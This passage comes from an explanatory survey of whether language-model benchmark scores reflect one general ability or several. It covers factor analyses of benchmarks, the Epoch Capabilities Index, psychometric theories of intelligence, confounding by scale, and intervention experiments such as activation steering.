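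He also repeated the analysis within separate periods, using the four benchmarks other than GPQA Diamond:

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer reads this as the rise and fall of a general factor. In his account, developers first made the same kind of model larger, so all capabilities improved together, and then began to specialise, for example in models that reason at length before answering. These numbers are poor evidence for that explanation, though it may well be true, because the 64% comes from only four models. His shuffled tables for the preceding period had seven models and no real correlations, yet the first component still reached 64% about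 one time in twenty. With four models, chance would produce such a figure more often. Krakauer calls the two-factor pattern in the last period merely descriptive.

The earlier drop, from 92% to 80%, is also uncertain. With seven models, a correlation of 0.73 between two benchmarks has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.96, which includes the previous period's 0.90.

Krakauer makes a further claim about what lies beneath the general factor. After removing the first component from the scores on the five benchmarks, he found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He concludes that models gain in one capability at the expense of another. But the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the first component, so what is left of a model's five scores must add up to roughly zero.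 If the $p$ remainders have equal variances, setting the variance of their sum to zero gives

$$p\sigma^2 + p(p-1)\sigma^2\bar r = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \bar r = -\frac{1}{p-1}$$

For five benchmarks that is −0.25, almost exactly what he found. The average therefore tells us nothing about trade-offs.

The pairs that stay positive, MATH with GPQA Diamond (+0.59) and GSM8K with HumanEval (+0.53), are more informative. They also correlate strongly after the time trend is removed from the scores, at 0.86 and 0.90, while GSM8K and GPQA Diamond correlate at only 0.47. Removing a time trend doesn't force any correlation to be negative. So there are hints of two clusters in Krakauer's data, one for hard reasoning and one for routine execution, even though parallel analysis never supported a second factor.

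### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

Epoch AI compared benchmarks in pairs instead of extracting factors. It used rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the models and so aren't distorted by scores flattening out near 100%. The median correlation across 17 benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category (mathematics, coding, reasoning or other) and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, though Epoch AI's notes on the method give these two figures the other way round, presumably by mistake. For some pairs, only five models had scores on both benchmarks.

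If every pair of categories had these median values, the correlation between any two would be 0.68/0.79, or 0.86, after correcting for test error. Any two categories would then share 74% of their variance, leaving 26% of each unshared.

Epoch AI cites this agreement as the motivation for its index. The main practical difficulty was that an old model and a new one may have no test in common. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, solves this by placing models and benchmarks on one scale. The approach resembles item response theory, which schools use to compare students who sat different exams. The paper uses the capability formula from the first section, with a whole benchmark $b$ in place of a single task. A model $m$ has capability $C_m$, and the benchmark has difficulty $D_b$ and slope $\alpha_b$:

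$$\text{expected score} = \sigma(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b))$$

An invented example, in which all slopes are 1, shows how the joining works. An older model scores 88% on an old benchmark and 50% on an intermediate one. A newer model scores 88% on the intermediate benchmark and 50% on a new one. A score of 50% means that capability equals difficulty, and 88% means that capability is 2 units higher. If the intermediate benchmark has difficulty 0, the older model has capability 0 and the old benchmark has difficulty −2. The newer model then has capability 2, and the new benchmark has difficulty 2. The two models share only one test, but the formula places them 2 units apart and predicts that the older model would score 12% on the new benchmark, which it never took.

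With real data the estimates never agree this neatly, so Epoch AI fits all of them together. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index now uses 41 benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. One version of GPT-5 mini has an index value of about 142. *Interpreting ECI* lists that model's scores as 78% on a set of mock competition problems and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder mathematics benchmark.

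The formula gives each model a single capability value, so the index assumes a general factor and cannot reveal a second. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that highly specialised models may score low even if they are very capable in their field. Epoch AI therefore also publishes separate versions for software engineering, mathematics and cybersecurity. Its *Domain-specific ECI* explains that these versions keep the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index, but re-estimate each model's capability from one field's benchmarks alone. The cybersecurity version also adds some benchmarks of its own.

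### What the single score leaves out

Epoch AI ran a principal component analysis on the data behind the index to look for further dimensions. It kept benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores, and estimated each missing score from the five most similar models. Every benchmark has a positive weight on the first component, but that component accounts for only about half of the variance.

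In parallel analysis a second component was borderline. It gives positive weights to tests of agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks with tools: running errands in a simulated company, operating a computer, building factories in the game Factorio. Its negative weights fall on tests of video understanding and visual physics, and on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The five models with the highest scores on this component are all Claude models from Anthropic, and the five with the lowest are all from OpenAI. Epoch AI named it "Claudiness" and attributes it to Anthropic's focus on agentic coding. (Whether such patterns reveal one deep ability or many separate investments is a question for the next section.)

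The component could partly result from how Epoch AI estimated missing scores. If the models most similar to a Claude model are mostly other Claude models, the estimates would make the family look more uniform than it is. Still, the component matches what Anthropic has said and done, and a random pattern would be unlikely to separate the models so cleanly by developer.

In August 2026 another group of researchers rebuilt the index with four axes. Each benchmark has a positive loading on every axis, and a strong skill can make up for a weak one. They added axes partly because they included nine levels of human performance, from average people to committees of experts, alongside the AI models. Most people solve the abstract puzzles of the ARC-AGI benchmarks but do little better than guessing on GPQA, while many models show the opposite pattern. A single scale can't produce both orderings.

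The researchers named the axes after the benchmarks that define them most purely:

- **Fluid intelligence:** ARC-AGI and the visual physics test from Epoch AI's second component
- **Scientific knowledge and reasoning:** GPQA, FrontierMath and tests of hazardous biology and chemistry
- **Agentic capabilities:** long software and office tasks
- **Legacy question answering:** older benchmarks that most recent models have never taken

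Agentic work separates from advanced mathematics here, as in Epoch AI's analysis. The two analyses use many of the same scores, so their results aren't independent, but their agreement makes it less likely that the agentic dimension is an artifact of one method.

The count of four axes is less certain. Only 6% of the table cells had a score, and repeated runs produced different axes until the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists on every skill and that a new model probably improves on its predecessor in the same family. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. The legacy axis may also reflect when people stopped running certain tests more than it reflects a distinct skill. Still, four axes predicted left-out scores much better than one.

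### Why the counts differ

| Study | Models | Tests | Factors | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three, correlated | 82% for all three |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | One general, one narrower | 65.6% for the general factor |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | One | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | One | 90% (77% without the time trend) |
| Epoch AI | Those with eight or more scores | Published since 2023 | One, plus a borderline second | About 50% for the first |

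The last column mixes two kinds of percentage. Krakauer and Epoch AI used components, which include test error, while the other three used factors, which exclude it. The first component in Ilić and Gignac's data would be at least 75% by the formula at the start of this section, compared with the 65.6% they report for the first factor. A good part of the apparent gap between their result and Krakauer's therefore comes from the difference in method.

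The number of factors found also depends on the method used to count them. In every study that reports a single factor, that number came from parallel analysis, which missed the two clusters in the earlier coding and biology example because each had too few tests. If Epoch AI's medians of 0.79 and 0.68 replace the correlations in that example, the eigenvalue for a contrast between categories exceeds 1 only with eight or more benchmarks per category. Epoch AI had 17 benchmarks in four categories, and with about four per category the eigenvalue is 0.65. Parallel analysis of such a table would give one factor even if the categories were real. In Ilić and Gignac's data, parallel analysis also gave one factor, but a one-factor model fit poorly according to the fit indices.

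The choice of tests probably explains why Epoch AI's first component is so much smaller. Its data include video, computer use and games, whereas Krakauer's five benchmarks consist of short questions, arithmetic problems and programming tasks. The time span of the sample also contributes. Epoch AI points out that benchmarks correlate more highly when they cover models from many years, because a model from 2019 ranks below one from 2025 on almost anything. Removing the time trend lowered Krakauer's figure by 13 percentage points, which is a direct measure of this effect in one sample.

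The smaller factors depend most on which models are sampled. Burnell and colleagues' factors depended on a mix of tuned and untuned models, Epoch AI's second component separates two developers, and the four-axis index had to accommodate humans. These contrasts may not appear in a different sample.

Each study used its own table of scores, so nobody can tell exactly how much each of these causes contributes to the disagreement. The ADeLe Team, which developed a rival approach to evaluation, mainly blames two of them, changing populations of models and sets of tests that are too small and too similar. A capability cannot appear as a factor if nearly all models of a generation have it, like reading English, or if nearly all lack it. Language models have neither the stable structure of human abilities nor the diverse tests that psychologists spent decades developing for people.

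Language models could have only one to three underlying capabilities and still be uneven, doing very well at one task and very badly at a similar one, so the team goes too far in calling these two ideas inconsistent. A factor that explains 75% of the variance leaves 25% for this unevenness. And no factor will show unevenness that every model shares, such as being good at algebra and bad at reading clocks.

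### Rating what each task demands

The ADeLe Team instead defines the capabilities before looking at any scores. Its system, published in *Nature* in 2026, has 18 capabilities, including attention, several kinds of reasoning and knowledge of different sciences. A written rubric for each capability sets out levels of demand, and every task gets a rating on each rubric. The evaluators then test a model on many rated tasks and record how its success rate falls as each demand rises, which gives a profile with 18 entries. To predict whether the model will solve a new task, they compare this profile with the task's ratings.

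A task's rating for the mathematical knowledge it demands stays the same when a developer releases a better model, whereas the values in Epoch AI's index depend on which models and benchmarks are in the data. The team also used the ratings to compare the capabilities that 14 benchmarks are supposed to measure with those they actually measure. Nine benchmarks had no overlap, and the highest overlap was 40%. If benchmark names are this unreliable, sorting tests into "mathematics" and "reasoning", as Epoch AI did, will blur any real boundary between the two.

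The evidence for the approach is how well it predicts which tasks a model will solve. The team tested 15 models, from early GPT-3 descendants to OpenAI's o1, and measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a task the model solved had received a higher predicted chance of success than a task it failed. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. AUROC ranged from 0.78 to 0.88 for new questions from familiar tasks, and from 0.73 to 0.85 for kinds of task the predictor had not seen before. This small drop suggests that the profiles capture something that carries over to new tasks. However, all 15 models are now old, and the team calls for an updated version.

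The number 18 isn't comparable to the counts in the table above, because the team chose it. The team says that the initial choice of categories matters little as long as the profiles predict well. Scores on two of the 18 categories could still rise and fall together across every model tested so far. An evaluator can use the ratings to check that a set of tests covers both chemistry and biology, but would still need scores from many models to find out whether the two capabilities correlate.

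## Why scores rise together across models

Language models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, but several different causes could produce this pattern. Psychologists have argued for a century about the same pattern in human test scores, and most of their explanations are also plausible for language models. Some other causes, such as training budget, apply only to language models. The cause matters to evaluators because it determines whether a change in one capability carries over to another.

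### Explanations from human intelligence research

Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that people's scores on different mental tests correlate positively. He later attributed these correlations to general intelligence, or *g*, a stable trait that produces the scores but cannot be observed directly (Marsman and Rhemtulla, 2022, *Guest Editors’ Introduction to The Special Issue “Network Psychometrics in Action”*). In the earlier example of two coding and two biology tests, this would mean that each language model has a certain amount of *g*, and that a model with more of it does better on all four.

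On this view, *g* causes the scores, as temperature causes the readings on a set of thermometers. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) contrasts this with an economic index, which summarises how companies are doing but doesn't cause any company to do well. Psychologists call a factor "reflective" if it causes the scores and "formative" if it only summarises them. According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, most statistical models of intelligence assume the factor is reflective. The formula for a factor model is the same in both cases, so good fit does not justify that assumption.

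Godfrey Thomson realised by 1914 that the data did not require a general factor, according to *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009). He proposed that the mind consists of many small components, which he called bonds, and that each test draws on a sample of them. In this model, two tests correlate because their samples overlap.

Suppose a language model's abilities rest on $N$ components, such as individual facts and procedures. The components are independent of each other and each varies between models with a variance of 1. A test score is the sum of the components the test uses, and each test uses a random 60% of them. The score then has a variance of $0.6N$. Two tests have about 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, of all components in common, and only those contribute to their covariance, so

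$$r = \frac{0.36N}{\sqrt{0.6N \times 0.6N}} = 0.6$$

This calculation includes no general ability, and it doesn't even require a component that every test uses. With 1,000 components and 20 tests, the expected number of components that all 20 tests use is 0.04.

If two tests use shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the components, their correlation is $\sqrt{p_1}\sqrt{p_2}$. A single factor with loadings $\sqrt{p_1}$ and $\sqrt{p_2}$ would produce the same correlation. If every test uses 60% of the components, an analyst will therefore find a general factor with a loading of about 0.775 on each test and excellent fit indices. Thomson's model can also reproduce the whole four-test matrix, with correlations of 0.8 and 0.6, if tests share 80% of their components within a field and 60% across fields. *Measuring mental capacity*, which compares a modern version of Thomson's model with Spearman's, calls the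 two statistically indistinguishable, although they give radically different accounts of how the brain works.

In Thomson's model, a loading equals $\sqrt{p}$, so tests that use more components should load more heavily on the general factor. Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck objected that some very narrow tests also have high loadings. They added that brain damage sometimes impairs one specific ability, whereas the model predicts general impairment. Van der Maas and colleagues, who report these objections, doubt that the evidence for them is robust.

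In 2006 van der Maas and others proposed a third explanation, mutualism, in which abilities help each other grow. A child with a larger vocabulary finds it easier to learn to reason, and better reasoning helps the child to work out what new words mean. For a language model, the equivalent might be that a model which reads better learns more chemistry from the same textbook. The equation comes from the study of animal populations:

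$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = a_i x_i\left(1 - \frac{x_i}{K_i}\right) + a_i \sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij}\frac{x_i x_j}{K_i}$$

Here $x_i$ is the level of ability $i$, $a_i$ is its growth rate, $K_i$ is the limit it would reach alone, and $M_{ij}$ is the help it gets from ability $j$. Growth stops when

$$x_i = K_i + \sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij} x_j$$

When two abilities help each other equally, both values of $M$ are $c$. If their limits $K_1$ and $K_2$ are uncorrelated and have equal variance, their final levels still correlate at $2c/(1+c^2)$, which is again 0.6 when $c = 1/3$. With ten abilities that all help each other equally, a $c$ of only about 0.08 produces the same correlation. Van der Maas and colleagues note that equal help between all abilities implies exactly the same covariances as one factor with equal loadings.

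There is some direct evidence for mutualism in people. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* followed 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those with larger vocabularies at the start gained more in reasoning, and those who reasoned better at the start gained more in vocabulary. The mutualism model fit these changes better than a model based on *g*. But the study was observational, so an unmeasured cause of both could still be responsible.

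According to one objection to mutualism, the correlations should be weak in young children and strengthen as the abilities help each other. Gilles Gignac argues that *g* is instead already stable from the age of three, though van der Maas and Kan dispute his premise. Researchers could check this more easily with language models, by testing many of them at several points during training to see whether scores on different tests start out nearly uncorrelated.

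Kovacs and Conway's 2016 theory of overlapping processes is a newer version of Thomson's idea. Van der Maas and colleagues describe it as combining specific processes, which only some kinds of test use, with general "executive" processes, which many kinds use. In a language model, keeping track of intermediate results might be a general process, while knowledge of Python syntax would matter only for coding. In this theory, *g* is a summary of the overlapping processes, not one of them. Kovacs and Conway say their version, unlike Thomson's random sampling, can predict which tests will correlate more strongly than others.

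Van der Maas and colleagues point out that several of these explanations could be true at once, and they think a century of research has produced no consensus on where *g* comes from. They conclude that a single factor in the scores doesn't imply a single module in the brain. The same reasoning applies to language models, where there are more possible explanations for a single factor.

### Scale, date, data and developers

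In the earlier example of schoolchildren, age made shoe size and reading ability rise together. A variable that makes two measures correlate by affecting both is called a confounder. Scale could be a confounder for language models, since a developer that can afford more parameters and computation can also afford to improve many capabilities.

Release date is another possible explanation, as a proxy for larger budgets, better training methods and other changes over time. When Krakauer removed the time trend from his data, the average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71.

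Differences between developers can have the same effect. Suppose two developers release equal numbers of models, and one developer's average is two points higher on each of two tests. Within each developer's models, the standard deviation on each test is one point and the two scores are uncorrelated. The correlation across all the models is 0.5. An analyst can remove this effect by subtracting each developer's average from its models' scores. That would also remove much of Epoch AI's "Claudiness" component, which mostly separates Anthropic's models from OpenAI's.

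Krakauer mentions overlapping training data as another possible cause, because nearly all developers start from the same public internet text. This can only be part of the explanation, because text that every model has learned equally well adds nothing to the correlations, just as the ability to read English adds nothing when all models have it. Training data can produce correlations only where its amount or quality varies between models. For instance, some developers filter out more low-quality pages than others, which might help with both coding and biology.

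Finally, developers know which benchmarks matter to customers and work on many of them at once. A larger budget therefore raises many scores together, even if the work on each capability has no effect on the others. Benchmark designers in turn react to what the models can already do, and Krakauer calls this a feedback loop that human testing lacks.

### Adjusting the four tests for scale

A partial correlation is the correlation that remains between two measures after the analyst removes the part of each that a third variable predicts. For tests $A$ and $B$ and log scale $S$ (researchers use the logarithm because each doubling of scale tends to bring a similar gain),

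$$r_{AB \cdot S} = \frac{r_{AB} - r_{AS}\,r_{BS}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{AS}^2)(1-r_{BS}^2)}}$$

Suppose all four tests in the coding and biology example correlate with log scale at √0.6, or about 0.775. For a coding test and a biology test, the partial correlation is

$$\frac{0.6 - 0.6}{0.4} = 0$$

and for two tests in the same field it is

$$\frac{0.8 - 0.6}{0.4} = 0.5$$

Scale accounts for all of the correlation between the fields, but some correlation remains within each field. The eigenvalues of the adjusted matrix are 1.5, 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5, so the Kaiser criterion gives two factors, compared with one for the original matrix.

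This result depends on measuring scale correctly. Suppose the analyst knows only each model's parameter count, which correlates at 0.8 with the scale that matters. Each test then correlates with log parameters at only 0.62, and the partial correlations between tests are 0.35 across fields and 0.68 within them. The 0.35 comes entirely from the poor measure of scale, though it could be mistaken for evidence of a general ability beyond scale.

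### Predicting complex tasks from simple scores

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) relates scale and capabilities in a single set of equations. Earlier scaling laws related training computation directly to performance, but each law applied to one family of models, and most families had only three to five members. Ruan and colleagues wanted to use many families together, although some families perform far better than others with the same training computation.

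They therefore assumed that computation produces a few capabilities and that these capabilities determine all the scores. For a model $m$ in family $f$,

$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f, \qquad B_{i,m} \approx \gamma_i^{\top} S_m$$

$S_m$ is the list of the model's capabilities and $C_m$ is its training computation. The family's efficiency is in $\theta_f$, which gives the rise in each capability per unit of log computation, and $\nu_f$ is the family's starting level. $B_{i,m}$ is the result on a standard benchmark $i$, and $\gamma_i$ gives the benchmark's dependence on each capability. For a more complex task with error rate $E_m$ between 0 and 1, they used

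$$\sigma^{-1}(E_m) \approx \beta^{\top} S_m + \alpha$$

where $\sigma^{-1}$ undoes the S-shaped logistic curve, and the analyst estimates $\beta$ and $\alpha$ for each task.

Ruan and colleagues used PCA to derive capability measures from the scores of 77 models in 21 families on standard tests, including tests of knowledge, common sense, arithmetic and programming. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance and the first three for about 97%. They interpreted the three as general capability, reasoning and programming. Among models whose training compute they could estimate, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute within each family, and this relationship explained more than 90% of the variance.

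Ruan and colleagues used the equations to predict how well GPT-4 would do on agent tasks, working from models weaker than GPT-3.5 and from simple benchmarks alone. They also used models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to predict some abilities that other researchers had thought would appear suddenly at large scale. They estimate that 10 to 20 well-chosen models are enough to make such forecasts for a new benchmark.

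But predicting well doesn't require knowing why the scores rise together. If a developer trains small, medium and large models by the same recipe, only $C_m$ changes, so all three capabilities move together along a straight line. Mathematics will then correlate almost perfectly with programming, whether or not they share a mechanism. Different recipes give more information. The 77 models included CodeLlama and StarCoder, which were trained specifically on code, and this may be why programming appeared as a separate component.

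### Kearns's structured capabilities model

Kearns objected that the first component in such an analysis is largely a proxy for model size. His leaderboard data covered 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, such as detecting sarcasm, reading tables and tracking shuffled objects. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. Size, measured as the logarithm of parameter count, accounted for 12% to 52% of the variance in scores, depending on the task. When he subtracted the scores predicted from size, the average correlation fell to 0.48, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 62% to 49%.

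So a good deal of correlation remains, though it doesn't necessarily reflect a general ability. The number of parameters doesn't measure how much text a model learned from, and the near-copies on the leaderboard share the quality of their originals. Two models of equal size can therefore differ in ways that affect all 19 scores.

Kearns's structured capabilities model keeps the error term of factor analysis and adds size as an influence on each capability. For language model $j$ with $n_j$ parameters,

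$$f_j = w \log n_j + \varepsilon_j, \qquad x_j = L f_j + e_j$$

The list $w$ gives the effect of size on each capability, and $\varepsilon_j$ is the part of the capability that size doesn't predict. The other symbols have the same meaning as in ordinary factor analysis. Kearns used five factors, the number that parallel analysis recommended for the raw scores, and straightened the score curves first, as described earlier. The table compares his factor model with and without size:

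| Factor model | CFI | RMSEA | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without size | 0.984 | 0.062 | 222,038 | 222,703 |
| With size | 0.978 | 0.068 | 218,743 | 219,439 |

AIC and BIC are lower, and therefore better, when a statistical model makes the data more probable or has fewer unknowns. Both improve when size is included. CFI and RMSEA are slightly worse with size, probably because the model must then also explain how size relates to all 19 tasks through only five capabilities. This adds 14 restrictions. If they were correct, $\chi^2$ should rise by about 14, but it rose by 580. Size probably affects some tasks in ways that the five capabilities don't capture.

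Kearns also concludes that including size shows the general factor to be illusory, but straightening the score curves broke up the dominant factor, and including size had little effect. In an ordinary factor model of the untransformed scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks share. The three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14% in a factor model that used the straightened scores and ignored size, and for 41%, 36% and 14% in the structured model, which included size.

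The three factors may not be different capabilities. The first covers easy tasks, such as counting objects, and rises early as models grow. The second covers sarcasm and logical deduction and rises later. The third involves keeping track of several steps and is mostly present in the largest models. A single ability measured with easy, medium and hard tasks could produce much the same pattern if the transformation did not fully straighten the curves.

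Kearns then tested how well each approach predicts a new task. He set one of the 19 tasks aside and estimated the capabilities from the other 18. He used the 80% of models with the lowest scores on the missing task to learn how it depends on the capabilities, and then predicted the scores of the top 20%. This resembles the situation of an evaluator who has to forecast a stronger model. The average squared errors on the transformed scale were:

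| Prediction based on | Average error | Average without "temporal sequences" |
|---|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.156 | 0.894 |
| Principal components, as in Ruan and colleagues | 1.473 | 0.994 |
| Size alone | 3.561 | 2.354 |

The structured model did better than principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.637). About 70% of the gap in the averages comes from a single task, "temporal sequences" (last column). This evidence gives little reason to prefer either method.

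Size alone predicted the missing tasks less well than the capabilities did. This result is more telling, because size should have done nearly as well if the capabilities only measured size. In the ordinary factor model, size explained 47% of the variance in the dominant factor, and Kearns reports that it explained only 25% in the general factor that Ilić and Gignac found. Calling the capabilities "a proxy for scale" is therefore too strong, at least when scale means the number of parameters.

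### When adjusting for scale removes the ability

Adjusting for scale is the right way to remove it as a confounder. If a large budget pays for separate work on coding and biology, the partial correlation between coding and biology scores correctly falls to zero.

But scale may also raise a general ability, which then raises both scores. Adjusting for scale then removes part of what the analyst wanted to find. For example, children's scores in spelling and reading comprehension both depend on how well the child reads, which improves with age. If all children of the same age read equally well, the partial correlation adjusted for age would be zero, and a careless analyst would conclude that spelling and comprehension have nothing in common.

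The partial correlations of 0 and 0.5 in the four-test example fit both explanations. Scale may have improved coding and biology separately, or it may have fully determined one general ability on which both depend. Kearns says that his data give no rigorous basis for causal claims and suggests that researchers intervene on the mechanisms inside models.

An evaluator who only wants to predict scores can choose between the two correlations without knowing what causes them. The unadjusted correlation is the relevant one for summarising models of very different sizes, because the summary should reflect those differences. An evaluator deciding whether a biology test can replace a chemistry test for next year's largest models, which may all be of similar size, needs the correlation among models of that size. In the example, that correlation is zero between fields, so a coding score would not help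 predict the biology scores of equally large models.

### The "deep" and "contingent" worlds

Epoch AI distinguishes a "deep" world, with one underlying ability, from a "contingent" world, with many abilities that developers improve separately. This distinction is close to the one between Spearman's theory and a shared budget.

The best argument for the deep world comes from the early successes of language models. Epoch AI recalls that models trained only to predict the next word of fairly unselected web text overtook specialised systems on one language task after another. Nobody had done separate work for each task. The forecast of GPT-4's agent performance also fits, since developers had presumably put much less work into agent tasks at that time than they do now. (Ruan and colleagues found that programming skill in particular drove the agent scores, though, which suggests something narrower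 than a single ability.)

Supporters of the contingent view can point out that developers now spend heavily on specialised training data, including practice environments for particular industries. Much of that spending would be unnecessary if any improvement raised all capabilities. Epoch AI considers this stronger evidence than Claudiness, the pattern in which Anthropic's models excel at agentic coding without being exceptional at advanced mathematics. It is not conclusive, because training in one industry's environments might also improve a model at unrelated tasks. Ilić and Gignac lean towards a similar view, suggesting that benchmark scores may reflect achievement, meaning what a model has learned from its training, more than intelligence.

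In the contingent world, progress stays broad only as long as developers keep investing in each capability, so a field they neglect should fall behind, whereas in the deep world it would improve anyway.

Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual that no model has trained on, and checking whether its scores rise with general capability. The scores should rise in the deep world and stay flat in a fully contingent one, since nobody has worked to improve them. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't tell what is unusual for a model. Epoch AI also suspects that people focus more on benchmarks where the best models do badly, which would make the world look more contingent than it is. Evaluators could reduce this bias by writing a large set of odd tasks in private, fixing the list before they test any model, and publishing the results for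 every task.

A positive result would count against the fully contingent world but would not establish that there is a single ability. If Thomson was right, a new task would draw on thousands of components that models had already acquired for other purposes, and better models would have more of them. Scores on the new task would then rise with general capability, as they would if Spearman was right.

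### Differences between models and changes in one model

A complete explanation of why models differ from each other would still not tell us what happens when someone changes a single model. The psychologist Peter Molenaar has argued for years that results about differences between people need not carry over to processes within one person, a point that *A Novel Approach to Measuring an Old Construct* applies to cognitive tests. Such results carry over only if every individual has the same structure of abilities and that structure does not change over time, conditions that statisticians call ergodicity.

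In *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020) tested this with 101 adults aged 20 to 31, who each did nine speed and memory tasks on about 100 days. They computed one set of correlations by comparing people with each other, as an intelligence test does, and another by comparing each person's good days with that person's bad days.

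The general factor was much weaker within people. The researchers measured how evenly all nine tasks contribute to the first component, on a scale with a maximum of 3. The value was 2.93 between people and 2.08 within them, which fell to 1.06 after they removed gradual changes such as improvement through practice. They also used the correlations between people to predict a person's daily ups and downs on one task from the other eight. With gradual changes removed, these predictions were no better than guessing the person's usual score on almost all tasks.

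One explanation for the mismatch is that people differ from each other in genes and schooling, which stay the same from day to day, while one person's scores may change with sleep or mood. These two sets of causes may affect different tasks. The mismatch also occurs outside intelligence tests. *Person, Population, Mechanism* describes research in which fear and avoidance correlated positively between people, though a few individuals avoided things less when they were more afraid.

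Language models violate both conditions for ergodicity. Developers build them with different architectures and data, and further training changes their abilities. In the four-test example, a model that scores one standard deviation higher on a coding test will on average score 0.6 standard deviations higher on a biology test. This is true when an evaluator picks a different model from the table. It says nothing about the biology score after a developer takes one finished model and trains it further on code. That depends on the cause of the correlation:

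| Cause of the correlation | Effect on biology of further training on code alone |
|---|---|
| One general ability | Biology improves if the training raises that ability, but not if it raises only skills specific to coding |
| Overlapping components or processes | Biology improves to the extent that it uses the components the training improved |
| Abilities that help each other grow | Biology improves only if the model goes on learning biology afterwards |
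| A budget that paid for both | Biology stays the same |

In any of these cases, the model could also get worse at biology if the new training overwrites something it needs for that subject, even though the correlation across models is 0.6.

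## How interventions test for a shared mechanism

Researchers can test whether further training on code changes a model's biology score. But the result is easy to misread, because almost any change to a model changes several scores, often for reasons unrelated to a shared mechanism.

### Three ways to change a model

To test whether training on one capability improves another, a researcher can train one copy of a model on code and another on general text, using the same amount of computation, and then test both on biology. If both copies gain 3 points in biology, the gain is not specific to code. The extra training may have taught both copies the answer format that the test expects, for example. The general text should contain neither code nor biology, since a control that learns biology would hide a real effect of the code.

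**Removing one capability.** The researcher can leave documents about a subject out of the training data, "unlearn" it (train the finished model to stop producing the relevant knowledge), or set to zero the weights that matter most for it. Each method needs its own control:

- for filtered data, a model trained without an equal amount of randomly chosen text
- for unlearning, a model that has unlearned an unrelated topic by the same method
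- for disabled weights, a model with equally many random weights set to zero in the same layers

A model trained without the documents never acquires the knowledge, whereas unlearning may only stop a model from expressing it. In that case the capability looks lost, although better prompting could bring it back.

Researchers can change a language model's internal activations without changing its weights. Each layer adds its results to a list of numbers called the residual stream, and researchers can "steer" the model by adding a vector to this list while it runs. As a control, they add a random vector of the same magnitude, because a large enough vector in any direction may disturb the output.

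*Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) used random vectors as a control in an experiment on Qwen 3.5-2B, a small 24-layer model. Srivastav recorded the model's activations on 20,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese and found a direction that separated the two languages. Adding a multiple of this direction at layer 18 while the model answered English prompts made 99.4% of the output characters Chinese. With random vectors of the same length, only 2.7% were Chinese, so the effect depended on the vector's direction and not only on its length.

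In another of Srivastav's examples, Llama-3.2-1B refused a harmful request in Spanish. Steering switched the answer to English, but the model still refused. This is a small example of a dissociation, since the edit changed one behaviour but not another.

### Measuring spillover

Spillover is the effect of an intervention on a measure it was not aimed at. To compare it between experiments, researchers can express it as a ratio. For an intervention aimed at capability $A$, the spillover to capability $B$ is

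$$S_{A \to B} = \frac{(\Delta B - \Delta B_{\text{control}})/s_B}{(\Delta A - \Delta A_{\text{control}})/s_A}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the change in a score, and $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the standard deviations of the two scores across a reference set of models. A value of 1 means both scores moved equally far in standard deviations, 0 means $B$ did not move, and a negative value means $B$ moved in the opposite direction to $A$.

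In a hypothetical experiment, a researcher disables the weights that matter most for coding in one copy of a model and those that matter most for biology in another. Control copies with random weights disabled score the same as the unchanged model.

| Copy of the model | Coding | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 80 | 75 |
| Coding weights disabled | 40 | 73 |
| Biology weights disabled | 79 | 30 |

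Suppose the standard deviation across models is 20 points for coding and 10 for biology. Disabling the coding weights lowers coding by 2.0 standard deviations and biology by 0.2, so the spillover is 0.2/2.0, or 0.10. Disabling the biology weights lowers biology by 4.5 standard deviations and coding by 0.05, so the spillover is 0.05/4.5, or about 0.01.

Given the earlier correlation of 0.6 across models, a different model that scored 40 points lower on coding would on average score 12 points lower on biology. The damaged copy scores only 2 points lower on biology, so most of what makes the two scores rise together across models is not in the weights the researcher disabled.

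Even that conclusion needs a long test, because a claim of dissociation requires showing that a score hardly changed. If the biology test has 200 questions, the 95% interval for the 2-point drop runs from a gain of about 7 points to a loss of about 11, so the true spillover could be as high as 0.53. With 2,000 questions, the upper end falls to 0.24. Both figures treat the two test runs as independent, and asking both copies the same questions should narrow the interval. The spillover ratio is also meaningless if the intervention barely changed its target score, so researchers should report both changes alongside it.

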